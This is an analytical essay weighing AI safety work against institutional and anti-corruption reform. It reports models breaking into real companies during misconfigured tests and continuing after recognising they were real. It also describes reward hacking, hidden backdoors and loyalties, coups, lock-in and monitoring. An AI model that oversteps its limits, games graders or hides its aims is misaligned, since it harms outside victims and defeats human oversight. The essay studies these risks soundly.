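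In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the company was real, but continued. In a second test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. The model had reasoned early on that this would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. In a third test, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised the company was real.

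The earliest incident dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In a follow-up letter to the company, US Representative Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. The complaint is justified, since Anthropic looked for breaches only after a competitor had publicly disclosed its own accident.

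Ordinary care would probably have prevented all three. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had properly checked that the connection was closed before the tests, and nobody watched the tests closely enough. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check the connection before every test and to make sure the task can be solved. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. Meta and Google also had misconfigured tests in 2026 that led to breaches of real organisations.

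Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July and began notifying the victims on the 27th. In another case, OpenAI took longer to tell Australia about access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A company may need time to work out what its agents did, so delay does not prove concealment. But until the owners of a system know about an intrusion, they can't change passwords or warn people whose records are at risk.

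Employees are another source of reports, and companies can discourage them from speaking up, lawfully or unlawfully. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and had threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. The chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. OpenAI released former staff from the promise and said it had never cancelled anyone's shares.

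Anthropic judged its own breaches more harshly over time. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company deserves credit for these revisions, but they are also a reason for someone outside it to investigate.

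### What a model learns from broken tasks

The best evidence that safe AI depends on maintenance comes from training, where a model that can earn its reward by cheating on a broken task may learn to cheat elsewhere.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. In February it had thrown away three days of training after a model began addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. Staff also found that some training had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which could teach it to hide its real reasons. They traced this to wrong settings and other problems to a build-up of messy code. In April the company stopped all changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of them for repair. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings as false alarms.

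To find out what happens without such checks, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

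That comparison is good evidence that broken tasks can cause misalignment. It does not show how much they contributed to the breaches, because ordinary training contains a far smaller proportion of broken tasks. Anthropic also has an interest in finding that its quality control works. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to treat alignment research and maintenance as separate, because checking whether practice tasks are broken helps determine the goals a model learns.

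### Who benefits from the upkeep

Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers into this kind of work, on teams for security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. The transfer started in April (Fortune, 2026), after Anthropic's security team had concluded, among other things, that Mythos was now valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to try to steal. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, before anyone discovered the breaches. The transfer was therefore not a result of the breaches, although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported it alongside the company's response to them.

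Anthropic says that this effort missed evaluations, especially those in outside firms' environments. A plausible economic explanation is that a company has good reason to protect its model and its customers' data, because it loses heavily if they are stolen, but if one of its tests harms a stranger, the stranger bears much of the harm. AI maintenance as a whole is therefore not neglected, but companies are more likely to neglect the maintenance that mainly protects other people, and outside pressure is most useful there.

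### Pledges, shareholders and the decision to stop

Managers also have to be willing to stop work when a report reaches them. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its conditions for building more powerful models. Under the new version, it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones set the pace. The policy instead relies on regular risk reports and on public goals, which Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists under security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

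Anthropic acted lawfully in dropping the pledge, and its reasoning may be right. But managers are most tempted to carry on when the race is close, and the pledge no longer applies then. Anthropic still paused outside security tests of unreleased models after the July incidents, and it kept its riskier training tasks on hold for several weeks. Axios pointed out that the company had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own guardrails. A voluntary pause can save lives, but managers can end it whenever they want.

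OpenAI has automated part of the decision to pause a model. According to Fortune, its new monitoring tools are meant to alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and to pause the model if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. This helps because nobody has to argue for stopping while a launch date approaches, although the same managers can still switch the tools off.

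OpenAI originally hoped its legal structure would protect such decisions from investors. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a company that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' returns. When the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the board left. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The change removed the cap on returns, but the nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint directors.

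Some critics regard this as institutional corruption, because investors' money seems to have pulled OpenAI away from its founding purpose. Its defenders reply that the purpose requires computers that no charity could afford. This is a public dispute over purpose rather than a fraud, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change and obtained conditions before allowing it. One condition requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

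act65 (2025), in *Future AI Overlords vs. Present Corporate Greed*, argues that misaligned AI will most likely come from a company that is legally bound to maximise shareholder value, and that fixing corporate incentives is therefore "a necessary first step". Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so neither has that legal duty. The worry about incentives survives the correction, because both still need investors, and usually only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue a Delaware company for neglecting its public purpose. But the argument shows at most that incentives matter. A company can close an internet connection before anyone has reformed capitalism.

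### Outside checks and the law

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's risks comes from Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company's 186-page August risk report revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5. ITPro noted that METR had already published its review of OpenAI's breach when its review of Anthropic was still only planned. Anthropic credits two government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with materially improving the security of its systems. Companies in both countries submit to these tests voluntarily.

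Political conflict can make even a government's finding hard to use. In June 2026 the White House had a report on a way to bypass the safeguards of Fable, another Anthropic model. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the report at Anthropic's request and told The Atlantic that the model was working as intended (quoted in Willison, 2026). It had refused to review insecure code for security problems but had agreed to fix it, which is useful for defence. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her. The article's headline described a White House "war" against the company, and readers who could not see the report had little way to tell whether the hazard was real or the finding was a political attack.

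Polarisation also makes rules short-lived. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Boeing's agreement with prosecutors had faults, but it was backed by a criminal charge.

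Some American states have gone further. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. But it defines these incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic danger, so Anthropic's three breaches probably fall outside it. A law that covers only disasters leaves out near misses, which have taught aviation a lot about safety.

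The AI industry spends heavily to influence future laws. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group on the other side. This spending is lawful, but it could still be institutional corruption, as Lawrence Lessig uses the term, if legislators come to depend on the donors more than on the voters. It isn't regulatory capture in the strict sense, because the United States barely has a federal AI regulator.

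### Was anyone corrupt?

The public record on these AI cases contains nothing like Boeing's admission that its employees deceived a regulator. Anthropic's breaches look like mistakes. The company dropped its pledge openly, OpenAI changed its structure openly, and the political donations were lawful.

However, "error" can be too mild a word. Krueger, a computer scientist, objects to calling it just an accident when engineers disable a self-driving car's emergency brake because they fear it will make the car look overly cautious beside its rivals. In his view, they chose looking good over safety, whatever they told themselves. His example suggests asking whether anyone knew of the hazard and ignored it to gain something. Anthropic states that neither it nor Irregular knew the connection was open, and nobody has shown otherwise. A company that skipped the same check today to save a week could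 not claim it was unaware of the risk.

The AI failures of 2026 weaken the case for putting corruption first. They show a need for inspectors, better test set-ups and a duty to report, and a campaign against bribery and fraud would have prevented none of the breaches. Some maintenance work, such as protecting whistleblowers and keeping auditors independent, is also part of fighting corruption, but most of it is separate.

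### Why some researchers want to work on institutions

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Casper calls AI safety an "unsexy struggle" that will never end. He expects powerful AI to spread, as most important technologies have, and eventually come under the control of some reckless or malicious people. AI that does exactly what these people want would not protect anyone from them, just as nuclear weapons do what their owners intend and the danger of nuclear war remains. He wants the field to concentrate on building government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters.

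Casper also thinks it very unlikely, given the history of engineering disasters, that an AI catastrophe will come from people who were following the best safety practices of their time. Anthropic's breaches support this view to some extent, since precautions that any security engineer would recognise were missing. In the discussion of his post in 2025, he went further and thought it more likely than not that alignment methods were already good enough. That is much harder to believe now that models have recognised a real company and continued attacking it.

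Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, reaches a similar position with a different argument. He argues that deep knowledge of nature can be used for both good and harm, as when quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and nuclear weapons. There may be undiscovered, cheap ways to kill most of humanity, and a highly capable AI would speed up their discovery whether or not it obeyed its owners. Developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but others can undo that training cheaply. Nielsen cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, in which a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful with pandemic viruses. Alignment work also makes AI easier to sell, and so hastens its arrival. Nielsen would rather people worked on the kinds of safety that markets do not supply.

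Nielsen's claim that alignment work speeds up AI is plausible. But if the speedup did more harm than the alignment work did good, the world would be safer if AI companies spent less on safety, which hardly anyone who worries about AI believes. Some of his readers also thought he had paid too little attention to rebellious AI, since systems that already ran robots and infrastructure could harm people without discovering any new weapon. Others replied that institutional defences only delay the danger, whereas an aligned superintelligence might protect people permanently.

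Caleb Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, borrows a comparison with fire from Nielsen. People became safer from fire mainly through building codes, better materials, alarms, insurance and fire brigades, and much less through safer matches. Watney considers technical alignment enormously important, but he argues that because nobody knows which rules AI will need in three years, the best investment is in institutions that can learn, act and correct their mistakes. He has a stake in this argument, since he leads public policy at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and is hiring people for this work.

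Watney's proposals are unusually specific, including a properly funded CAISI (about $84 million a year, he estimates), independent auditors, more expert staff for Congress, and a pool of engineers with security clearances who can move between companies and government. He also wants an AI version of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The past summer showed the need for one, because companies largely investigated their own accidents and decided what to release. Watney wants the details of reforms ready in advance, because legislatures often do nothing for years and then act within weeks of a shock. He also warns that if one party adopts a policy as its own, the other will oppose it and later dismantle the institution.

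A 2022 essay took a more radical position. It urged effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to give up research on the safety of superintelligent AI altogether. Its author argued that clever code could not contain such a system, so people would have to rely on physical limits, which only competent governments could impose. The essay is right that containment needs enforcement, but somebody would still have to work out which limits would contain the system, and the author admitted to not knowing how to reform governments.

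Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, agrees that the field now has to think about politics, but he worries more about it doing so badly. In a talk in Boston, he blamed environmentalists for making climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. He expects people who worry about AI to divide into two camps. One fears that anybody will be able to make a bioweapon and wants central control. The other fears that a few officials or companies will control everything and wants power spread out. Each camp's remedy makes what the other fears more likely, so Ngo wants any powerful AI regulator to face strong checks, like those a constitution places on each branch of government. On this view, building capable institutions isn't enough, because a capable agency in the hands of a corrupt government could be worse than a weak one.

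### Are the two kinds of work rivals?

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected that Casper wrote as though technical and institutional work competed. He said most alignment researchers he knew already accepted that a technical solution would not be enough, and many talked about politics all the time. He argued that to avoid extinction, humanity must either never build superintelligence, or both find a safe way to build it and make sure that everyone who matters follows it. He thought each of these would be very hard.

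Byrnes drew a comparison with laboratories that handle deadly viruses. Some have less protection than they should, but nobody concludes that inventing the most secure type of laboratory was a waste of time. He argued that one group should design it and make it cheap, another should press scientists to use it, and a third should argue against the riskiest experiments. Casper replied that he did not want alignment research to stop. He was addressing the leading companies and their allies, who he thought gave it more weight than its usefulness justified.

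By then, Byrnes and Casper disagreed only about how much effort each side of the problem should get. Byrnes is right that if safety needs both a method and people who follow it, success at one achieves little without the other. Casper may still be right that too few people work on one side. Whether the two sides compete for the same money and staff is a separate, practical question.

Byrnes's division also supports the best argument against prioritising institutional work, which is that good institutions cannot apply a method nobody has found. Boeing's inspectors could have demanded a second sensor, but an AI inspector who finds that a model deceives its developers may have nothing to demand except more research. That is a real limit, but institutions can still forbid or delay a system they don't know how to fix, just as a regulator can ground a plane without knowing how to make it safe.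 The less anyone knows about the remedy, the more safety depends on being able to keep the system switched off, which requires trustworthy tests, legal authority and officials who can withstand lobbying.

Another of Casper's readers doubted that the struggle would be endless. The reader argued that once AI is far more capable than people, it will have changed every institution, so today's institutional problems need managing for a few decades at most. If so, the work is not "neverending", but it becomes more urgent, and auditors, for example, are still needed now.

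In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser set out, without endorsing it, the reply that no special effort is necessary because the people in charge will respond when they have to. The structure of the argument came from the researcher Carl Shulman. According to this argument, there will probably be visible signs before advanced AI arrives, and leaders who see them will take precautions because their own lives are at stake too. Those precautions will be good enough, because leaders can find good advice by simple means, such as listening to Nobel prizewinners, and early AI systems may help with the technical work.

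Muehlhauser was not much reassured. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10 per cent. He also noted that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, as with climate change and the 2008 financial crisis, and he expected their precautions to fall short. Events have so far favoured the optimists on visible signals, because the breaches of 2026 were very clear warnings. Companies responded within weeks by pausing some of their work and building monitors, but the American government produced an accord that nobody can enforce. Small accidents cannot test whether such precautions will be good enough for much more capable systems.

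The discussion under Muehlhauser's post also included a case in which investigators followed up on a finding and proved it. In 1994 two finance professors, Bill Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange almost never quoted certain prices for heavily traded shares. The most likely explanation was that the dealers were colluding to overcharge investors, which cost the public billions of dollars. A lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission then forced the firms to hand over truckloads of recorded telephone calls. On the first tape he played, two dealers were fixing prices. This work depended on public price data and on the lawyer's legal power to demand the tapes. METR, by contrast, reads only what an AI company agrees to show it.

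## Would advanced AI entrench corruption or help to end it?

The Nasdaq dealers needed one another's help to fix prices, and recordings of their phone calls exposed them. Most large abuses of power also need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or employees, who can refuse an order or report it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take over the government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. At the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002, internal auditors found $3.8 billion of expenses disguised as investments and took the evidence to the board.

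A corrupt plot is more likely to stay secret when it needs fewer people. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. These figures are invented, and real people don't decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others and a frightened staff may all keep quiet. But they show how much a corrupt ruler could gain from AI that follows orders.

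### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this check without anyone plotting to take it away. The paper applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI, so an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and boycotting, but institutions' dependence on human work and thought may matter even more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

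In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national output is paid to workers. Companies sell what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most jobs more cheaply, that link would weaken. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to rivals that didn't, and people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take. In the milder version, people live well on investments or state payments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

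*Gradual Disempowerment* compares states that rely on AI to rentier states, which live on income such as oil sales instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Rulers who don't need taxpayers have less reason to educate or listen to them. AI could also replace police and soldiers and help a government stop protests before they start. Officials would have respectable reasons to want AI civil servants too, because these take no bribes and build no rival centres of power, if anyone can control them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think such a state might have less low-level corruption. But a government that no longer needed the public could stop serving it, which even without bribery would be institutional corruption on the largest scale.

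An ideology that ruins the societies that hold it tends to disappear with them, which has naturally limited harmful ideas. AI systems that write and spread most of what people read could keep such an ideology going. In a small example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became part of the training data for later models, and people then found it easy to bring out the same character in other companies' models. AI systems could also test huge numbers of political stories to find the most divisive, which would create a new source of affective polarisation.

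Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to rescue a failing economy, or an alert public to rescue the state, can move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. If it regulates AI-made media to protect the public, it gains power over what people read. Giving voters more control over the state makes it more vulnerable to manipulated opinion. Companies that profit from AI can also lobby for rules that increase their profits, much as tobacco companies influenced laws and attitudes for decades.

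Governments may not neglect people whose work they don't need. Democratic governments court retired people, for example, because they vote. Research on oil is also divided. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that good institutions, if already in place, can survive when a government depends less on its people's work, which is a reason to reform them early. But even Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers, so no country has tested what happens when a government doesn't need their work at all.

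The scenario also assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques the mechanisms in this account and a similar one, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption the whole group shares.

### Coups with obedient machines

*AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, considers deliberate seizures of power. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The people most likely to use it for a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

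A head of state could openly demand that military AI obey him even when his orders are illegal. He would not have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve little, since AI could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped him.

A company's chief executive might instead use a hidden loyalty, which nobody else would have to know about. He would first replace his researchers with AI systems that obeyed only him, then tell those systems to train the next model to appear law-abiding while secretly serving his interests. That model would help to build its successor and pass the loyalty on, until the armed forces were using one of its descendants.

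Some experimental evidence suggests that a model can hide its purpose. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. However, the trigger the researchers planted was far simpler than a loyalty subtle enough to guide a coup and survive several generations of training.

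Exclusive access would make both kinds of coup easier. If a few people kept the best model to themselves, perhaps citing security, they would have the equivalent of millions of expert advisers, while the officials meant to check them would have much weaker tools.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend testing models for hidden loyalties, disclosing what they can do, monitoring how people use them, and securing them against tampering by insiders. Most of these measures would also protect against misaligned AI. But some only shift power from one group to another, as Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025. Government oversight makes it harder for a company to stage a coup but may make it easier for the government to. A test that finds every hidden loyalty would also find one that a well-meaning company had built in so that it could switch off its models if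 a government used them to seize power.

Someone plotting to use AI in a coup needs the AI to obey him. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did not do what OpenAI intended, and some of them refused to join in. Unreliable AI is therefore a poor tool for a coup. Research that makes AI more obedient removes that obstacle unless it also settles whom the AI should obey.

### Concentrated power without a coup

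Hadshar thinks a small group could end up in control without a coup. In one scenario she described, the United States still holds elections, but the small groups in each party that choose candidates rely on AI systems from large technology companies. Those systems are biased, so the groups choose candidates the companies like. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous state payments wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few people decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Lawrence Lessig already makes a milder version of this complaint about campaign donors, who influence which candidates can run before anyone votes.

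In her account, economic dependence leaves people less able to resist, and confusion about what is happening keeps them from noticing that they should. Both make a deliberate grab for power easier. She is especially concerned about journalists and judges, who may need AI to keep up with the flow of information and so could be misled by it.

Almost everybody would lose in this scenario, including many people who are powerful now, so they would have good reason to stop it. Hadshar accepts that this is a strong objection. She thinks AI might help the majority to organise faster, although the same tools would also help people planning a coup. She said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving, because her worry depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work.

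### Could AI make a regime permanent?

Bryan Caplan thought that a lasting tyranny would have to solve its succession problem and get rid of its rivals. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how AI that could do every task as well as a person might solve the succession problem without an heir. "Lock-in" is their term for the point after which some important feature of the long-run future is largely settled.

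An AI system trained to hold the founder's values could judge cases that the writers of a constitution never imagined. A written constitution can't do that, and later rulers can reinterpret it. To keep the values from changing by accident, the regime would store exact copies of the system in many places and use error correction, which lets computers repair damaged data. Other AI systems would replace the human staff. When a hard question came up, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it the relevant facts and follow its judgement.

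AI systems that keep learning might still drift away from the original values. If the drift is random, a majority vote of many copies can correct it. With 11 copies, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 6 in a million. But voting doesn't help if they all drift in the same direction, for example because they all encountered the same persuasive argument. A sufficiently cautious regime could keep them away from such arguments, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy.

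If this regime also had unchallenged military and economic power, it could watch everyone closely enough to prevent a rival from arising. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that it could last for at least millions of years. Hadshar adds that a single world power might not be necessary, because several rulers could have AI enforce a permanent agreement to divide the world between them.

These claims are about what would be technically feasible. Finnveden and his co-authors say little about how likely anyone is to do it, and they assume that people have learned to align AI, which nobody has yet done. Nobody can test a prediction about millions of years, but the argument would matter even over a much shorter period, since a tyranny that outlived its founder by even a few centuries would be new. The same methods could also preserve a democracy or a ban on terrible weapons, so much would depend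 on who was in power when they became available.

### AI against corruption

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that AI safety should come first because safe AI would make corruption much easier to solve. Corruption survives largely because nobody can watch every official, but AI could read every contract and invoice. An AI clerk would also have no debts to pay off or relatives to favor. If AI created great wealth and it was shared widely, fewer people would be desperate enough to steal. On this view, work on AI safety could solve both problems, while making government honest would not show anyone how to align an AI.

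There is some evidence that AI can help auditors. From 2003 Brazil used a lottery to choose which municipalities its federal auditors would visit. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy* (2025), trained a program to predict from municipal budgets where the auditors would find corruption. In their simulations, choosing municipalities by these predictions caught almost twice as many corrupt ones as the lottery, with the same number of audits. But officials might learn what a suspicious budget looks like and avoid it. A lottery also prevents mayors from using influence to get off the list.

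Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues (*Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, 2022) used more than 310,000 CVs to count the AI specialists at the 36 largest audit firms. When a firm's investment in AI rose by one standard deviation, its clients were 5 per cent less likely to have to restate their accounts later. This correlation may exist only because well-run firms are better at both auditing and hiring specialists. The same increase in investment was also associated with a cut of about 7 per cent in accounting staff after four years. Audits may therefore improve while leaving fewer people who could report a corrupt boss.

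### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI avatar, as minister for public procurement. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* explains that he wanted to show progress against corruption because Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030. Diella had started that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the website for public services. Rama now said it would award all public contracts and make tenders "100% free of corruption", but his government did not explain how people would supervise it, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*.

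The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, runs e-Albania and created Diella. According to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), special prosecutors obtained measures against eight people, including the agency's director and her deputy, on 16 December 2025. The case covers 19 AKSHI tenders worth up to about €59 million. Prosecutors allege that officials and businessmen chose the winners in advance and inflated the prices, and that competitors who complained faced threats and violence, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

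24 Orë's *OCCRP* relays a report by the investigative network of that name on the irony that AKSHI, an agency under investigation for rigged tenders, built Diella, the AI minister meant to fight corruption. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. That is a stronger claim than the prosecutors' allegations about AKSHI's contracts, which could be true even if Diella had no part in the scheme.

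AKSHI has kept its central role. Its director, who was under house arrest, left her post and was replaced by the head of the national cybersecurity authority, according to JavaNews' *Mirlinda Karçanaj jep dorëheqjen nga posti i drejtoreshës së AKSHI-t*. *Rama për "Albanian Digital Solutions"* (Cuka, 2026) reports that Rama called AKSHI an extraordinary success story in May 2026, as he launched a state company to build software that the government would otherwise buy from private firms. The OECD has since found that Albania runs its digital services in a more centralised way than any other country in the Western Balkans, with AKSHI in control of most of the work, according to *Gjithçka në duart e AKSHI-t* (2026). Centralisation has had benefits, since about 95 per cent of central government services were fully online by the end of 2025, but it also means that corruption in one agency could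 affect nearly all of them.

Diella has mostly been a spokesperson. In a video message, it introduced a new system of centralised purchasing, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported. But in October 2026, more than a year after the launch, the economy minister was still promising that procurement would start using AI that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. Rama has also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes his speech, in which he said that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. Allowing these checks is a sensible retreat from the original idea of an incorruptible machine.

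The Albanian case therefore can't show whether AI makes procurement cleaner, because AI does not seem to have been choosing the winners. It does show that even if software can't be bribed, the people who build it, choose its data and decide which contracts it processes can be. Some of AKSHI's own contracts were state secrets, so software that reads public tenders would not have examined them.

The argument for putting AI safety first has the same gap. It requires AI to be widely shared as well as safe, but technical research can at best make it safe. Companies and governments will decide who gets access, and corrupt ones may not share it. The argument is therefore a poor reason to delay institutional reform until AI is safe, though it is a good reply to anyone who wants AI safety to wait until corruption is solved.

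### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

Davidson considers AI-enabled coups about as important as a takeover by AI itself, and much more neglected. He has also argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than an AI doing so. One reason to think so is the danger from cruel leaders that Althaus and Baumann described, whereas developers at least try to train AI to be considerate. But if an AI seized power, that would show its training had failed, and its goals might leave no room for people. Most tyrants want living subjects, and some become milder with age. People will tend to fear the AI more if they think extinction is the worst possible outcome, but may fear the human more if they think endless oppression is worse.

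Davidson added that work to prevent coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people do it. One reader disagreed, counting the loss from an AI takeover as 1 and the loss from a human takeover as 0.1, and assuming that a successful coup ends the race to build AI and so removes the risk of an AI takeover. On these assumptions, the loss is 0.1 if the coup happens. If it is prevented, an AI takeover still has probability *p*, so the expected loss is *p*. Preventing the coup therefore makes things worse on average when *p* is more than 10 per cent.

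Another participant replied that *p* is probably lower in the cases where a coup could succeed. The plotter has to hand enormous power to AI systems, and if they give it back, alignment must be going fairly well. Others doubted this, because a misaligned AI might keep a human figurehead for as long as he was useful, and rival countries might go on racing. Even a moderate remaining risk changes the result. If *p* is 20 per cent and the chance of an AI takeover after the coup is still 12 per cent, the expected loss with the coup is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.208, slightly worse than the 0.2 without it.

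This dispute affects which problem should come first. If a human takeover would be as bad as an AI takeover, making AI obedient would prevent only one of them and may make the other more likely. Laws and checks on whoever controls AI would then have to be in place before alignment research succeeds. If a human takeover would be much less bad, misalignment should come first, and people working against coups should avoid anything that makes misalignment more likely. If nobody can align a very capable AI, no dictator will control one for long, and work on who controls it will achieve little. People who are more optimistic about solving alignment therefore have more reason to work on institutions.

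That reasoning applies only to institutional reforms that limit what the leaders of AI companies, governments and armies can do with AI. It gives no special priority to fighting bribery for building permits or most company fraud. Some of the work is also worth doing whichever takeover would be worse, because a test that can find a loyalty someone hid in a model might also find aims that nobody put there.

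## What does extra money or work achieve on each side?

The effect of extra money depends partly on how much people already spend on a problem, and spending on AI safety has risen very fast. A test that finds hidden loyalties in AI models may be well worth having, but another million dollars from a donor achieves little if others would have paid for the test anyway, or if nobody is free to do the work.

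### People and money in AI safety

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

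Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, lists the other large donors, including itself, in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals are rough because some donors give through others on the list, so the same money is counted twice. The 2026 total includes $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had published no list of its grants in this area. Many commitments cover several years, such as Coefficient's $70 million for the research group Redwood. The list covers mainly philanthropy, so it leaves out spending by AI companies on their own safety teams and by governments on bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

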